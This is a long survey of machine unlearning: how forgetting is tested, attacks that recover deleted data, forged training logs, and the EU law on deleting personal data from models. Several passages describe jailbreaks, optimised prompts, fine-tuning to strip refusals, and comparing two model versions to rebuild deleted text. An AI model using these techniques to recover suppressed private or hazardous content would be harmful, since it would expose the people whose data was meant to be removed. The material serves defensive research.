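No ranking of the three tests by strictness fits both the retrained model and the over-suppressed one, because a model that passes a stricter test should also pass the easier ones. The retrained model passes membership inference and relearning but fails on ordinary requests, because it learned some of the lines from the reviews. The over-suppressed model does well on ordinary requests and withstands fine-tuning, but it fails membership inference by a wide margin.

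The filtered model passes every test because the developer removed more than the poet's own files. It also contains less information about her, because critics often quote the poems they discuss and the filter removed that criticism too. The developer had to filter the data before training, so can't use this method for requests that arrive later. A filter can also use the wrong criterion. The restriction to open licences kept copyrighted pictures out of CommonCanvas's training data, but some of the holiday photographs it allowed showed Mickey Mouse.

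### BLADE

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, present a recent method that does well on some of these tests and poorly on others. It trains a small add-on to the model that makes it uncertain about each next token in the forget set. The penalty for one token is

max(0, 0.7 · log V − H),

where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and H is the entropy of its prediction, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible tokens. The greatest possible entropy is log V, so the training stops pushing on a token once the prediction reaches 70% of the maximum. With a vocabulary of 128,000, that is as uncertain as an even choice among about 3,800 tokens. Between these steps, BLADE trains on other data to repair any damage.

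The method resists black-box attacks well. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors, two standard jailbreak prompts succeeded in 2% to 3% of attempts, compared with about half for the weakest rival method. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also used software to search for a 20-token string that would bring back the answers. The search succeeded on none of 25 questions for the smallest forget set and on 2 of 25 for each of the larger ones.

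But when they fine-tuned the unlearned models once through the forget set, BLADE's overall score, which combines forgetting with general usefulness, fell by an average of 69%. The score of PDU, the closest rival, fell by 61%. They ran this experiment only once for each setting. It also has the weakness described in the third view, since fine-tuning on the forget set would teach a retrained model the answers too. The drop is good evidence that BLADE doesn't stop someone who has the weights and the original data, but weak evidence about how much of the content remained in the model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suspect that their method changes the model just enough to remove the content from its answers.

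The design also matters for removal because BLADE leaves the original weights unchanged and stores its changes in the add-on. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as an advantage, because switching off the add-on restores the original model if something goes wrong. For the patient, it would mean the company still has a working model trained on her records. If the company published the add-on as a separate file, anyone could switch it off.

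BLADE's membership scores were +88.4, +50.5 and +56.5 on the three forget sets. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues read positive scores as a sign that nothing leaks. They note that a high positive score nominally means over-unlearning, but argue that BLADE's good results on retained data show it forgot cleanly without damaging the model. Those results don't rule out over-unlearning, because a model can work well on retained data while the forgotten items stand out. If A for the retrained model were 0.5 and a single test had produced the score, +88.4 would correspond to an A of 0.94. The real score combines several tests, so this is only a rough guide.

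The model's answers support the same conclusion. On the smallest forget set, the retrained model gave the correct answers an average probability of 16.6%, and BLADE gave them 0.2%. BLADE also sometimes responds to questions about forgotten material with strings that aren't words in any language. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues prefer this to a plausible wrong answer, and suggest that a developer could convert such output into "I don't know". That seems reasonable for hazardous knowledge, but if the assistant gave either response only about people who had asked for deletion, it would reveal that the patient was one of them.

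The overall score, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues devised, hides this disagreement between standards. It rewards low probabilities on the forget set without limit, instead of measuring how close a model is to the retrained one, as TOFU's own statistical test does. BLADE therefore scores 0.808, while the retrained model, which was never trained on that data, scores 0.655. A developer who followed this score would move a model away from retraining equivalence while appearing to improve it.

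### One model for every use

The main objection to separate standards is that a developer usually releases the same model for all uses. Its weights may contain the patient's records, the novel and the biology. If the developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, the same person can attack all three. The assumption that an attacker on copyrighted text has only black-box access would be wrong. The gray-box knowledge that Shankar and colleagues associate with attacks on personal data is also freely available for every major family of open models. Because meeting one standard doesn't guarantee meeting another, the developer would have to meet all of them.

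Meeting several standards at once is harder than meeting one, partly because methods have different weaknesses. Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods and found that those that push a model's predictions away from the original's, such as negative preference optimisation, generally hold up better against fine-tuning on the forgotten material. Methods that scramble internal representations, such as RMU, hold up better against fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Someone with the weights can try both kinds of fine-tuning, so even resistance to relearning involves more than one standard.

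Fulfilling one unlearning request can also undo another. If a model has already unlearned some biology, training it to refuse requests for a novel amounts to fine-tuning it on an unrelated task. Fan and colleagues found that such fine-tuning can bring back hazardous knowledge, so a developer would need to repeat every earlier test after each new change.

The evidence on repeated removal requests covers only news articles. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues removed four sets of articles one after another, BLADE's overall score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55, while PDU's fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after the second set. The results could be quite different if the requests covered a mixture of medical records, novels and biology.

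The contents of a published model can need different levels of protection even though, as the objection says, they are all exposed to the same attackers. Someone who spends a week recovering a novel from a model's weights could have borrowed the book from a library, so the model has added little to what was available. The patient's diagnosis, by contrast, may not exist anywhere else outside her medical file. For hazardous knowledge, the relevant comparison is with the time and skill an attacker would need to learn the same thing from other sources. The developer therefore has a list of requirements, each specifying the content, the observer and how difficult recovery must be, and the model has to meet all of them.

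Two requirements for the same content can conflict. The patient may want the assistant to say nothing about her health and also to show no sign that it ever held her records. Training the assistant to refuse questions about her by name meets the first requirement but leaves such a sign. A company that hosts its own model could meet both by retraining without her records and declining medical questions about any private person, so that a refusal doesn't reveal who asked for deletion. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The model might then guess her diagnosis from what it learned about similar patients, even though her records would still be gone.

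## Can the developer and the person asking for deletion be trusted?

A patient who asks a company to delete her records has to take its word that they are gone. Honest compliance assumes she can trust the company, and usually that the company can trust her. But a dishonest company may keep benefiting from data it claims to have removed, and a dishonest requester may use the deletion process to damage the model.

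*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why a company might cheat: deletion can make its model worse, and deletion requires computation.

### Forging a training log

The company could show an auditor a training log to prove that it retrained without the patient's records. At each training step, the software usually takes a small group of examples, called a minibatch, works out how each example would shift the parameters, and applies the average shift. The log lists the minibatch for every step and the parameters before and after it. An auditor can repeat any step and compare the result with the log, but has to accept small differences because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

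Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, describe how a company can forge such a log. As a simplified example, take a model with a single parameter, w, which is its estimate of how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Each training step moves w halfway to the average stay in the minibatch:

new w = w + 0.5 × (average stay − w).

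Suppose w starts at 0 and the first minibatch contains the patient, who stayed for 6 days, and a man who stayed for 2. Their stays average 4 days, so w becomes 2. When she asks for deletion, the company finds two other people whose stays of 3 and 5 days also average 4, and writes them into the log in place of the first pair. An auditor who repeats the step gets 2, which matches the log. The company hasn't changed the model, and nobody can tell from the final value of w whether her stay contributed to it.

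In a real model, an exact replacement would have to match the average shift in every parameter, so a forger looks for a near match. Thudi and colleagues drew many minibatches at random from the remaining data and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. Large minibatches make this easier, because averages over many examples differ less from one another. They tested the method on single training steps of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The error was about 10⁻⁶ with minibatches of 1,000 images, and it stayed below 10⁻⁴ when they drew replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. A forger needs to replace only the steps that used the deleted item, because the rest of the log is genuine.

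*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) argues that these forgeries wouldn't fool a careful auditor because the replacement updates don't match closely enough. If the best available pair in the hospital example had stayed for 3 and 5.2 days, the step would give 2.05 instead of 2. An auditor who allows errors of up to 0.1 would accept that, but one who allows only 0.01 would not. The practical danger therefore depends on how exactly an auditor can reproduce the company's calculations, though a better forger might still find a closer match.

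### Whether forgery defeats the definition

Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can define unlearning by a model's parameters alone. If training on only the remaining data could also have produced the original model, a company could claim to have unlearned the data without doing anything. Alkhatib and colleagues use this to argue for output guarantees.

However, a forged log shows only that some sequence of minibatches could have led to these weights. (ε, δ)-indistinguishability depends on how probable the weights would be if the company retrained normally, with minibatches drawn at random. A sequence chosen to imitate the patient's records might almost never be drawn. Forging the log also doesn't make her diagnosis harder to extract.

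Forgeability is therefore a problem more for the evidence than for the standard. An auditor with a single model can't work out how often a procedure would produce it, so somebody has to examine the procedure. Thudi and colleagues say much the same about certified methods, which offer rigorous guarantees only if someone checks that the developer used them. Outsiders can check output guarantees more easily, but a dishonest company could still choose easy prompts for its own calibration.

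### Checks that a data owner can run

Zhang and colleagues sort verification schemes into two types. In one, called reproducing verification, someone repeats the steps in a log, as the auditor did above. Trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs can reduce the accepted error to zero.

In backdoor verification, the data owner adds altered examples to their data before training, such as pictures with a small pattern in one corner and the wrong label. The model learns to give that label to any picture with the pattern. The owner later asks the company to delete these examples, then tests the model with the pattern again. If the model still gives the wrong label, the company probably ignored the request.

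Zhang and colleagues devised two ways for a company to cheat. In the first, which can be called selective retraining, the company retrains without the deleted data but picks minibatches that imitate the ones that contained it. In the second, the company edits the original log and slightly changes the parameters so that they look new. The table combines two of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The scores measure how well the model classifies images, out of 100.

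| Model | Probability that the backdoor check reports deletion | Score on deleted images | Score on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | almost 0 | 100.0 | 85.3 |
| Honest retraining | 0.998 | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| Selective retraining | 0.997 | 82.4–83.8 | 81.9–83.1 |
| Edited log | almost 0 | 100.0 | 85.2 |

Selective retraining passes both types of check, even with zero tolerance, because its log is a true record of retraining. But in this experiment it kept almost nothing of the deleted images, scoring about the same on them as honest retraining, and it took slightly longer to run. Zhang and colleagues report larger gains when the deletions fall unevenly across classes. In that setting, one version scored 67.3 on new CIFAR-10 images, compared with 65.2 for honest retraining, but the results varied by several points between runs.

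Editing the log lets a company keep the full benefit of the data and save computation. The errors in the edited log were mostly below 0.001, so it would pass an auditor who allowed errors of that size, but the backdoor check caught it almost every time. Verification looks fragile if the auditor uses only one type of check, but in these experiments using both would have caught the cheat that a company had reason to try.

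Few people could run both. To use the backdoor check, the patient would have had to put false entries in her medical file before the company trained on it. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) similarly objects that existing schemes usually require altered examples from the start and cover only a small set chosen in advance. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) demonstrates that a company can also fine-tune a model to pass a check. In the paper's own scheme, the owner requests the deletion of "trigger" examples, then looks for a change in the model's response to a separate "reaction" example.

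*zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a company prove it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. It includes defences against two known forgeries, which choose replacement minibatches by repeated random sampling or by swapping each deleted item for its nearest neighbour. This is useful progress, but the scheme may not resist new forgeries.

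### Audits, third parties and orders to delete a model

Thudi and colleagues want auditors to examine the unlearning procedure itself. Both kinds of forgery depend on the company's freedom to choose minibatches. An auditor could remove much of that freedom by supplying the random numbers that determine the order of the minibatches, but would have to supply them before retraining starts.

Checking a few training steps afterwards is a poor substitute. Suppose the patient's record appeared in 3 of 100,000 steps. An auditor who repeated 1,000 steps chosen at random would have a 3% chance of checking any of those three. Repeating every step would take about as much computation as training the model.

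A trusted third party could supervise the retraining, though Alkhatib and colleagues warn that this adds complications. An auditor who inspects the data directly becomes another organisation with access to medical records. The audit also covers only one training run. Zhang and colleagues assume that the auditor can confirm that the company is using the model in the log. Even if it can, the company could keep a secret copy of what it was supposed to delete, as Garg and colleagues pointed out about deletion in general.

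A regulator could avoid the question of what remains in the weights by ordering the company to delete the whole model. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) cites a 2021 settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission and a California photo-storage company as a case where the duty to delete extended to trained models. It also quotes draft guidance from 2020 in which the UK's data protection regulator accepted that erasure might require retraining or "deleting the model altogether".

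The American case concerned allegations that the company had deceived its customers, so it is a better precedent for punishing dishonesty than for handling routine requests. Deleting a large model because one patient withdrew her records would usually be disproportionate. Deletion makes more sense as a penalty for forging a log, because the company would lose the model it hoped to keep. But a deletion order wouldn't remove copies that other people had already downloaded, and the regulator would still have to trust the company or inspect its servers to know that it had complied.

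### Requests that damage accuracy

A company that accepts deletion requests lets outsiders influence its model. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, studied an attacker who asks for the removal of images that were never in the training data. The attacker starts with real training images and changes their pixels slightly, then simulates the unlearning, measures how far the model's accuracy on retained images falls, and adjusts the pixels to make it fall further.

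They attacked gradient ascent and two variants that try to protect retained data. With full access to a CIFAR-10 classifier, they used ten altered images to lower its accuracy on retained images by an average of 91 percentage points. A classifier for ImageNet, a much larger collection, lost an average of 32 points with ten images and 95 with fifty. In the worst cases, accuracy on new images fell to 3.6% for CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%, and to 0.4% for ImageNet.

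The black-box results are less clear. The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 8.5% on CIFAR-10 after the attack, but its detailed results show a fall of at most 38 points on new images, which would leave a good classifier far above 8.5%. The black-box attacker also has to learn how much damage each trial request would do. This would be difficult if the company processed requests slowly and didn't report the results.

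Comparing each submitted image with a stored fingerprint of the original did not reliably catch the attack. The check has to accept compressed copies from honest people, and these can differ more from the original than the attacker's images do. A company that still has its training data can instead find the nearest stored image and unlearn that, so no altered image enters the process. Attackers can still choose which genuine images to submit. In 3,000 random selections of ten images, the worst raised the error on retained images to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal selection.

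### Data that makes deletion slow

Marchant and colleagues attacked the cost of deletion instead of the model's accuracy. Their target was Guo and colleagues' certified removal for linear models, which makes a quick approximate update after each request and keeps a running upper limit on the accumulated error, β. The software retrains from scratch when β exceeds

σε / √(2 ln(3/(2δ))),

where σ is the amount of random noise added during training. Full retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as a quick update.

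The attacker contributes slightly altered training examples, designed to add as much as possible to β when the company removes them, and then requests their deletion. When the model was trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, the company could normally handle 132 requests before it had to retrain, but only about 8 with the attacker's examples. For 500 requests, it would have to retrain about 55 times instead of 4. The model's accuracy was 95.4% with or without the attack, so the company wouldn't have noticed anything unusual before the requests arrived.

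On three other datasets, the attack reduced the number of requests between retrainings by 67% to 79%. It worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the company's own. The privacy guarantee still holds because the software retrains whenever it has to, but retraining this often defeats the company's purpose in using certified removal. A company can avoid this attack by using a method whose running time doesn't depend on the data, or by collecting requests and retraining on a fixed schedule.

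### Requests that erase something else

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "proxy" attack in which the attacker requests only deletions that the company allows. Unlearning one subject can damage an unrelated one if the language model represents both with similar patterns of activations. An attacker who wants to damage a model's knowledge of a medical term can therefore request the removal of other subjects whose representations overlap with the term's.

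Li and colleagues let the attacker choose which subjects to remove from a pool of 100,000, then unlearned them using gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation. Another language model scored answers from 0 to 1. The largest effect was on Llama 3.1, whose score on questions about certain demographic groups fell from 0.850 to 0.281, although no request had mentioned those groups. Across all settings, scores on the attacker's targets fell by 0.331 on average, compared with 0.082 for unrelated subjects. When the researchers removed the same number of subjects at random, scores on the targets fell by only 0.052.

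The attacker doesn't need the target model's weights. On Qwen 2.5, using a smaller model from the same family to choose subjects still lowered scores by 0.09 to 0.17, about half the effect of direct access.

The comparison with random requests is good evidence that the choice of subjects matters. It doesn't fully establish that overlap is the cause, because Li and colleagues matched the number of requests but not how thoroughly the model forgot each subject. Their defence repairs the damaged knowledge after unlearning, but it also brings back some of what people asked to remove. In one test on medical terms, it raised the target's score from 0.505 to 0.810, close to the original 0.830. The score on the subjects the company was supposed to remove also rose, from 0.522 to 0.655.

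### Requests that depend on the published model

Even honest requests can break a guarantee. Many proofs assume that deletions are fixed in advance, or at least don't depend on the models the company publishes. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Gupta and colleagues, points out that people may decide whether to delete their data after seeing what a model does with it. In an example from *Forget Unlearning* (2022), security researchers demonstrate a privacy attack on a minority group, and members of that group then ask for deletion.

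Suppose a company uses SISA, the method described earlier that trains a separate small model on each shard of the data, and assigns each record to one of two shards at random. Three of the records belong to siblings with a rare inherited condition. If all three land in the same shard, the published model reveals the condition, and one sibling notices and asks for deletion. Otherwise she does nothing. When she asks, the company retrains her shard without her record and leaves every other record in its original shard.

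Whenever she asks for deletion, the other two siblings are in the same shard. If the company retrained from scratch with a new random split, they would be together only half the time, so the unlearned model is more likely than a retrained one to have learned the family's condition. Had she decided before training to request deletion, the two probabilities would have been equal and the proof would have held. But her decision depended on the random split, which the company kept, so the split was no longer random once she had made the request.

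Gupta and colleagues use differential privacy to limit how much published models reveal about such choices, and extend the guarantee to requests that depend on those models. A company could also process all requests together before publishing the final model. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a person whose information still appears in the model's output after such a batch. He can't respond with another request, as he could if the company accepted requests after each new model. Blocking these requests would keep the proof valid but deny a remedy to the people it is supposed to protect.

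### Which uses are exposed

Privacy deletion is the use most exposed to dishonesty by both the developer and the people requesting deletion. The patient can't see the training data, and if the assistant never mentions her, she can't tell whether her data was removed or only suppressed. A forged log could deceive her and perhaps a regulator. Requests come from the public, who can open false accounts, contribute poisoned records and later withdraw them. People also request deletion in response to what the model reveals, so proofs for privacy deletion need to cover requests that depend on earlier models. The proxy attack is harder here if each person can remove only their own records.

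In copyright cases, a novelist who only wants to stop the model from regurgitating her book can test it herself, without the training log. One who wants her book to have no influence on the model faces the same problem as the patient, and the company has a financial reason to keep what it learned from the book. A false claimant could also publish altered text online, wait for the developer to collect it, and then demand its removal. A request to remove a character or a brand could be a proxy for something else.

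For hazardous knowledge, the developer or a public agency normally chooses the forget set, so outsiders have little chance to submit malicious or adaptive requests unless they help write it. The proxy effect can still happen by accident, for instance if removing knowledge about a pathogen damages the model's answers about a treatment. An agency with access to the weights can run its own attacks on the model and has little need for a training log. If the agency has to rely on the developer's tests, a developer who wants to release the model can report only the attacks that failed to recover the knowledge.

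## What privacy deletion requires

A patient who asks a company to delete her medical records may object that it had no valid legal basis for training on them, for instance because it never asked her. Or she may object that its medical assistant reveals her diagnosis, or would reveal it to someone who tried hard enough. The first complaint calls for removal, because a company that only suppresses her diagnosis still benefits from records it had no right to use, even if nobody can recover the diagnosis. The second calls for resistance to attack. European law, however, distinguishes the two complaints less sharply.

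### When the law treats a model as anonymous

The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. If a finished model contains none, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, and the patient has no right to make the company erase anything from it. Companies therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, advised those authorities on how to judge such claims.

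The EDPB accepts that personal data can remain in a model's parameters in mathematical form, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. It would call a model anonymous only if the probability that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is "insignificant". The probability that someone obtains such data by querying the model, intentionally or not, must also be "insignificant". Authorities have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or by anyone else.

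This test amounts to a threat model. The EDPB judges which means are reasonably likely by looking at the features of the training data and the model, the context in which the company releases the model, other information an attacker could get, the cost and time of getting it, and current technology and how it is developing. A model that anyone can use may have to pass harder tests than one that only employees can use. But authorities should also consider direct access to the model, including by people without authorization, so a company can't assume that nobody will steal the weights.

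The probability has to be insignificant for every person in the training data. Suppose a model trained on a million people's records reliably reveals one person's record. The average risk is one in a million, but the model isn't anonymous. A limit on the average leak rate, like the output guarantees described earlier, is therefore not enough to establish anonymity.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, turned the EDPB's test into practical advice in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The CNIL asks developers to consider attackers "from the weakest to the strongest" and recommends starting with the easiest attacks. In its example, a hospital trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports. Simple queries to the model extract personal data that came from the public text. The hospital can stop there and assume that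 the medical reports are just as exposed, or it can try harder attacks to see whether they are better protected.

According to the CNIL, a developer may be able to build a model that isn't anonymous into a system whose use falls outside the GDPR, but only if even a malicious user couldn't access the model by any reasonably likely means. Contracts that restrict access can support technical protection but can't replace it. A model can also lose its anonymous status when somebody invents a better attack. The developer may not be at fault if it couldn't have foreseen the attack and had documented a sufficient analysis, but the CNIL could still require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

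Two later developments could narrow which attackers count. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that data in which codes replace names isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't work out who the people are. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR, under which each holder of data would consider only the means of identifying people that it was likely to use itself. A developer might then argue that an outsider's extraction attack makes the data personal for the outsider but not for the developer. The CNIL's advice, published after both developments in January 2026, still uses the EDPB's broader test.

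### Data used without a legal basis

If the company had no legal basis for using the patient's records, she can request their deletion under Article 17, and an authority can order it even if she doesn't ask. The EDPB also lists stronger measures, including fines and, where proportionate, erasing the whole dataset or the model itself. When deciding whether to order such erasure, an authority can consider whether the company could retrain the model instead.

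The EDPB also considers a company that trains a model unlawfully on personal data and then makes the model anonymous. If the company can show that running the model no longer involves personal data, the EDPB thinks the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation and the unlawful training shouldn't affect that operation. This weakens the patient's first complaint considerably, because an anonymous model may keep skill it gained from her records, as in the earlier mathematics example, even though a model retrained without them would lack that skill.

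The authority can still punish the original violation, and national law may be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian rule against using data processed in breach of data protection law. But in the EDPB's reading, European law deals with unlawful training mainly through penalties and doesn't require the final weights to match those of a retrained model.

### When a company may refuse

If a model isn't anonymous, people have rights over it as well as over the training data. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), the CNIL calls retraining the most effective way to erase someone's data from a model, but also particularly expensive. Filters are cheaper, but they leave the data in the model. A company may therefore weigh the cost of each measure against the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure would do.

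In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model trained on many public sources. The developer may in principle refuse, because the model describes such people's roles correctly and retraining would be very expensive. In another example, an insurance model trained on real cases reveals details of how one man's claim was settled, and its developer must in principle offer him a solution. The patient's case is closer to the insurance example, because her diagnosis is sensitive and she isn't a public figure.

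A company normally has one month to respond to a deletion request and can take two more if the request is complex. Few developers could retrain a large model that often. The CNIL lets them collect requests for a periodic retraining and use filters in the meantime, or permanently if retraining would be disproportionate, but they must show that nobody can circumvent the filters. Taken literally, this is very strict, because a developer can test a filter only against the jailbreaks it knows about.

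The patient may also have to help prove that the model memorised her data. A developer isn't expected to keep training data just to answer such requests, and one that no longer has it may ask her for prompts that she thinks reveal her information. The EDPB similarly suggests that companies let people report regurgitation and how to reproduce it, so that the companies can try unlearning techniques. This helps a patient who found the leak herself, but not one whose diagnosis appears only after fine-tuning, which she has no means of doing. If the developer can't rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends that it tell her so.

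Search engines already work under a compromise of this kind. In the 2019 ruling, the EU's highest court required Google to hide results on its search engine's versions for EU countries, and at least to seriously discourage people there from reaching them another way, but not to hide them worldwide. The ruling therefore protects people mainly from ordinary users and tolerates some leakage to determined ones. It is a weak precedent for the patient's case because Google was linking to pages that other people had published, whereas the company trained on her records itself.

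### Finding out whose records a model has forgotten

An attacker can violate someone's privacy without extracting any text. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of people with one disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns her diagnosis. The EDPB and the CNIL both include this attack, called membership inference, among those that developers should test.

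The best attacks adjust to each record. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, use one called LiRA as a point of comparison. The attacker trains many "shadow" models of the same kind as the target, some with the patient's record and some without. The attacker then observes c, the target model's confidence in the correct answer for her record, and calculates

Λ = p(c | trained on her record) / p(c | not trained on her record),

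where p is how often the shadow models in each group produce a value like c.

Suppose her record is unusual, so that shadow models trained on it average 90% confidence and those trained without it average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in both groups. If the confidence values follow a bell curve and the target model's confidence is 85%, Λ is about 22,000, which is strong evidence that the target trained on her record. For someone with an ordinary record, both groups might average 95%, so Λ would be close to 1 and the attacker would learn almost nothing. An attacker who used a cut-off of 90% for everyone would miss her and conclude that the ordinary person's record was in the training data even if it was not.

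To attack an unlearned model, the attacker can also apply unlearning to the shadow models, then compare models that trained on a record and unlearned it with models that never trained on it. Xiao and colleagues warn that the attack becomes unstable if the attacker's unlearning process differs from the company's.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger. An attack that correctly identifies 10 people out of 1,000 with certainty and guesses at random about the rest is right about 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance, even though it has exposed ten people. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure how many forgotten records an attack finds at a given rate of false alarms. This measure is also closer to the EDPB's requirement that the risk be insignificant for every person.

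Their own attack, called the Reminiscence Attack, needs no earlier version of the model. It uses traces that unlearning leaves in the weights even when the model's answers look right. To find out whether an image classifier has unlearned a whole class of images, such as one person's face, the attacker trains the classifier on that class again and counts the steps until it recognises the class well. The attacker's confidence that the model once knew the class is

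1 − (steps needed / maximum number of steps).

If the maximum is 100 steps and the model needs only 10, the score is 0.9. A class that the model was never trained on might take 60 steps and score 0.4. Because the learning rate affects the result, the attacker averages the score over several rates.

To target a single record, the attacker fine-tunes the model on data the company kept, or on records that LiRA flagged as likely training data. Many unlearned models haven't fully converged. As fine-tuning brings them closer to convergence, their accuracy on the forgotten records rises abnormally far above their accuracy on new ones, which makes the two easier to tell apart with LiRA.

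The attack identified unlearned classes with up to 90% accuracy, and was up to 1.9 times as accurate as earlier attacks. For single records it was at most 1.12 times as accurate, so the result matters most when one person makes up a whole class. Without the weights, an attacker does no better than LiRA on single records.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a defence in which the developer first trains the model until its internal features for the forgotten data no longer resemble the original ones, then trains it on the retained data until training converges. This reduced their attack to nearly random guessing and took 2% to 12% of the computation of full retraining. The experiments covered only image models, and a language model trained on medical records might behave differently.

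### How a deletion can expose the person who asked for it

Even perfect retraining doesn't protect against someone who has the model from both before and after a deletion, as Neel and colleagues pointed out. Take a very simple model that predicts every patient's hospital stay from the average of past stays. Let n be the number of patients before the deletion. The deleted patient's stay was exactly

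n × (average before) − (n − 1) × (average after).

If ten patients stayed an average of 5 days, and the nine who remain after one patient's data is deleted average 4.5, that patient stayed 50 − 40.5 = 9.5 days. Neither average reveals this by itself. If she had not asked for deletion, her stay would have remained hidden in the average of ten.

Language models are far more complicated, but *TRACE* (2026) demonstrates an attack on them that also compares two versions of a model. The attacker has the weights of both but knows nothing about the deleted text. The attacker first compares the two versions' embeddings, the rows of numbers that represent tokens in the vocabulary. In many models, unlearning changes only the rows for tokens it processed, so the attacker can narrow the search to tokens whose rows changed.

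The attacker then builds sentences from those tokens. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and unlearning makes the deleted text more unexpected. If P₁ is a sentence's perplexity in the original model and P₂ its perplexity in the unlearned one, the sentence's score is

(P₂ − P₁) / P₁^A,

where A grows slowly with the length of the sentence. At the settings used in most of the experiments, A is about 3.15 for ten tokens. A deleted sentence whose perplexity rises from 2 to 20 would score about 2. An ordinary sentence that goes from 2 to 2.2 would score about 0.02, and gibberish that goes from 500 to 900 would score about a millionth. The attacker keeps the most promising beginnings, adds one token to each, and repeats this until the sentences are complete.

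The table shows the share of deleted texts that the attack reproduced in full from a 7-billion-parameter model after the developer unlearned eight texts at a time. The texts were either questions and answers about TOFU's fictional authors or sentences from the news articles in MUSE. For comparison, a simpler version of the attack ranked sentences only by their perplexity in the original model.

| Unlearning method | Authors, simpler version | Authors, full attack | News, simpler version | News, full attack |
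|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 28.8% | 95.0% | 37.5% | 93.8% |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 7.5% | 92.5% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 28.8% | 93.8% | 37.5% | 95.0% |

Most of these texts were therefore recoverable only because the attacker could see how the deletion had changed the model. The comparison probably understates this, because the simpler version also uses the list of changed tokens. When the developer unlearned 128 texts at once, the attack still reproduced 71% to 74% of them.

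The researchers had fine-tuned the models on the texts five times, which helped the attacker because the models had memorised the texts well. In a smaller model, the attack reproduced 76% of the news sentences after five rounds of training but only 51% after four. A record that appeared once among the trillions of tokens in a large model's training data would probably be much harder to recover.

An attacker who had only the token probabilities from both versions of the smaller model could still reproduce 55% of the sentences, compared with 76% with the weights. Adding noise during unlearning made reconstruction harder, but the model also forgot less. Exact retraining greatly reduced the attack's success, but not to zero. Retraining probably helps because it changes the whole model, whereas approximate unlearning mostly changes the parts that concern the deleted text.

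Companies have good reasons to keep both versions, such as undoing a faulty update or letting an auditor check the deletion. The measures that protect the patient from a dishonest company can therefore give an auditor or an engineer the means to reconstruct her record. Old copies outside the company are also a risk. The CNIL sensibly advises developers to give users the updated model, require them by contract to use it if necessary, and encourage people to delete older copies, but an attacker has no reason to follow this advice.

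Refusals and over-forgetting can also reveal who asked for deletion. The CNIL warns that a filter with a blacklist of people who objected can make membership inference easier, and it prefers general rules that mask everyone's personal data.

### Replacing a fact with a false one

Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, tried training a model to give a plausible false answer instead of refusing or producing gibberish. To protect someone's birthday, email address or home address, the developer picks a false value. The model then writes about ten varied sentences that state this value as fact, and the developer fine-tunes it on them. The researchers reason that the model needs to forget only the connection between the person and the date, not the person or the date.

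The researchers tested this on seven language models. After the treatment, none of the models gave the true value in response to direct or indirect questions, and their scores on tests of general reasoning stayed about the same. Ten sentences were enough when the researchers had used 1,000 to teach a model the true value, and 100 were enough when they had used 10,000. Treating one fact in a commercial OpenAI model and checking the result cost about $0.14, far less than retraining.

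Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues then attacked three of the smaller models with jailbreaks, optimised prompts and rounding their weights to 4 bits, and every attack failed. In the relearning test, they overwrote a fact about each of five people and assumed that the attacker knew the true facts about four of them. They fine-tuned the model until it answered correctly about all four, then asked about the fifth, but it still didn't give the true answer. They think relearning failed because it can reverse forgetting but isn't the opposite of overwriting.

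This is a very small test. If they used a single fifth person for each of the three models, there were only three trials, and asking about the same person many times doesn't add more trials. An attack that worked on 63% of people would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. Four facts may also be too few to recover a fifth, since Deeb and Roger's attack used hundreds.

Their results give a further reason for caution. One method they tested also trained the model on wrong answers, and it withstood their attack fairly well for invented birthdays they had recently taught the model, but not for facts from its original training. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues used both real birthdays that the models already knew and invented details added by fine-tuning. Researchers should repeat the relearning test with hundreds of facts from original training before a developer relies on Whiteout against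 someone who holds the weights.

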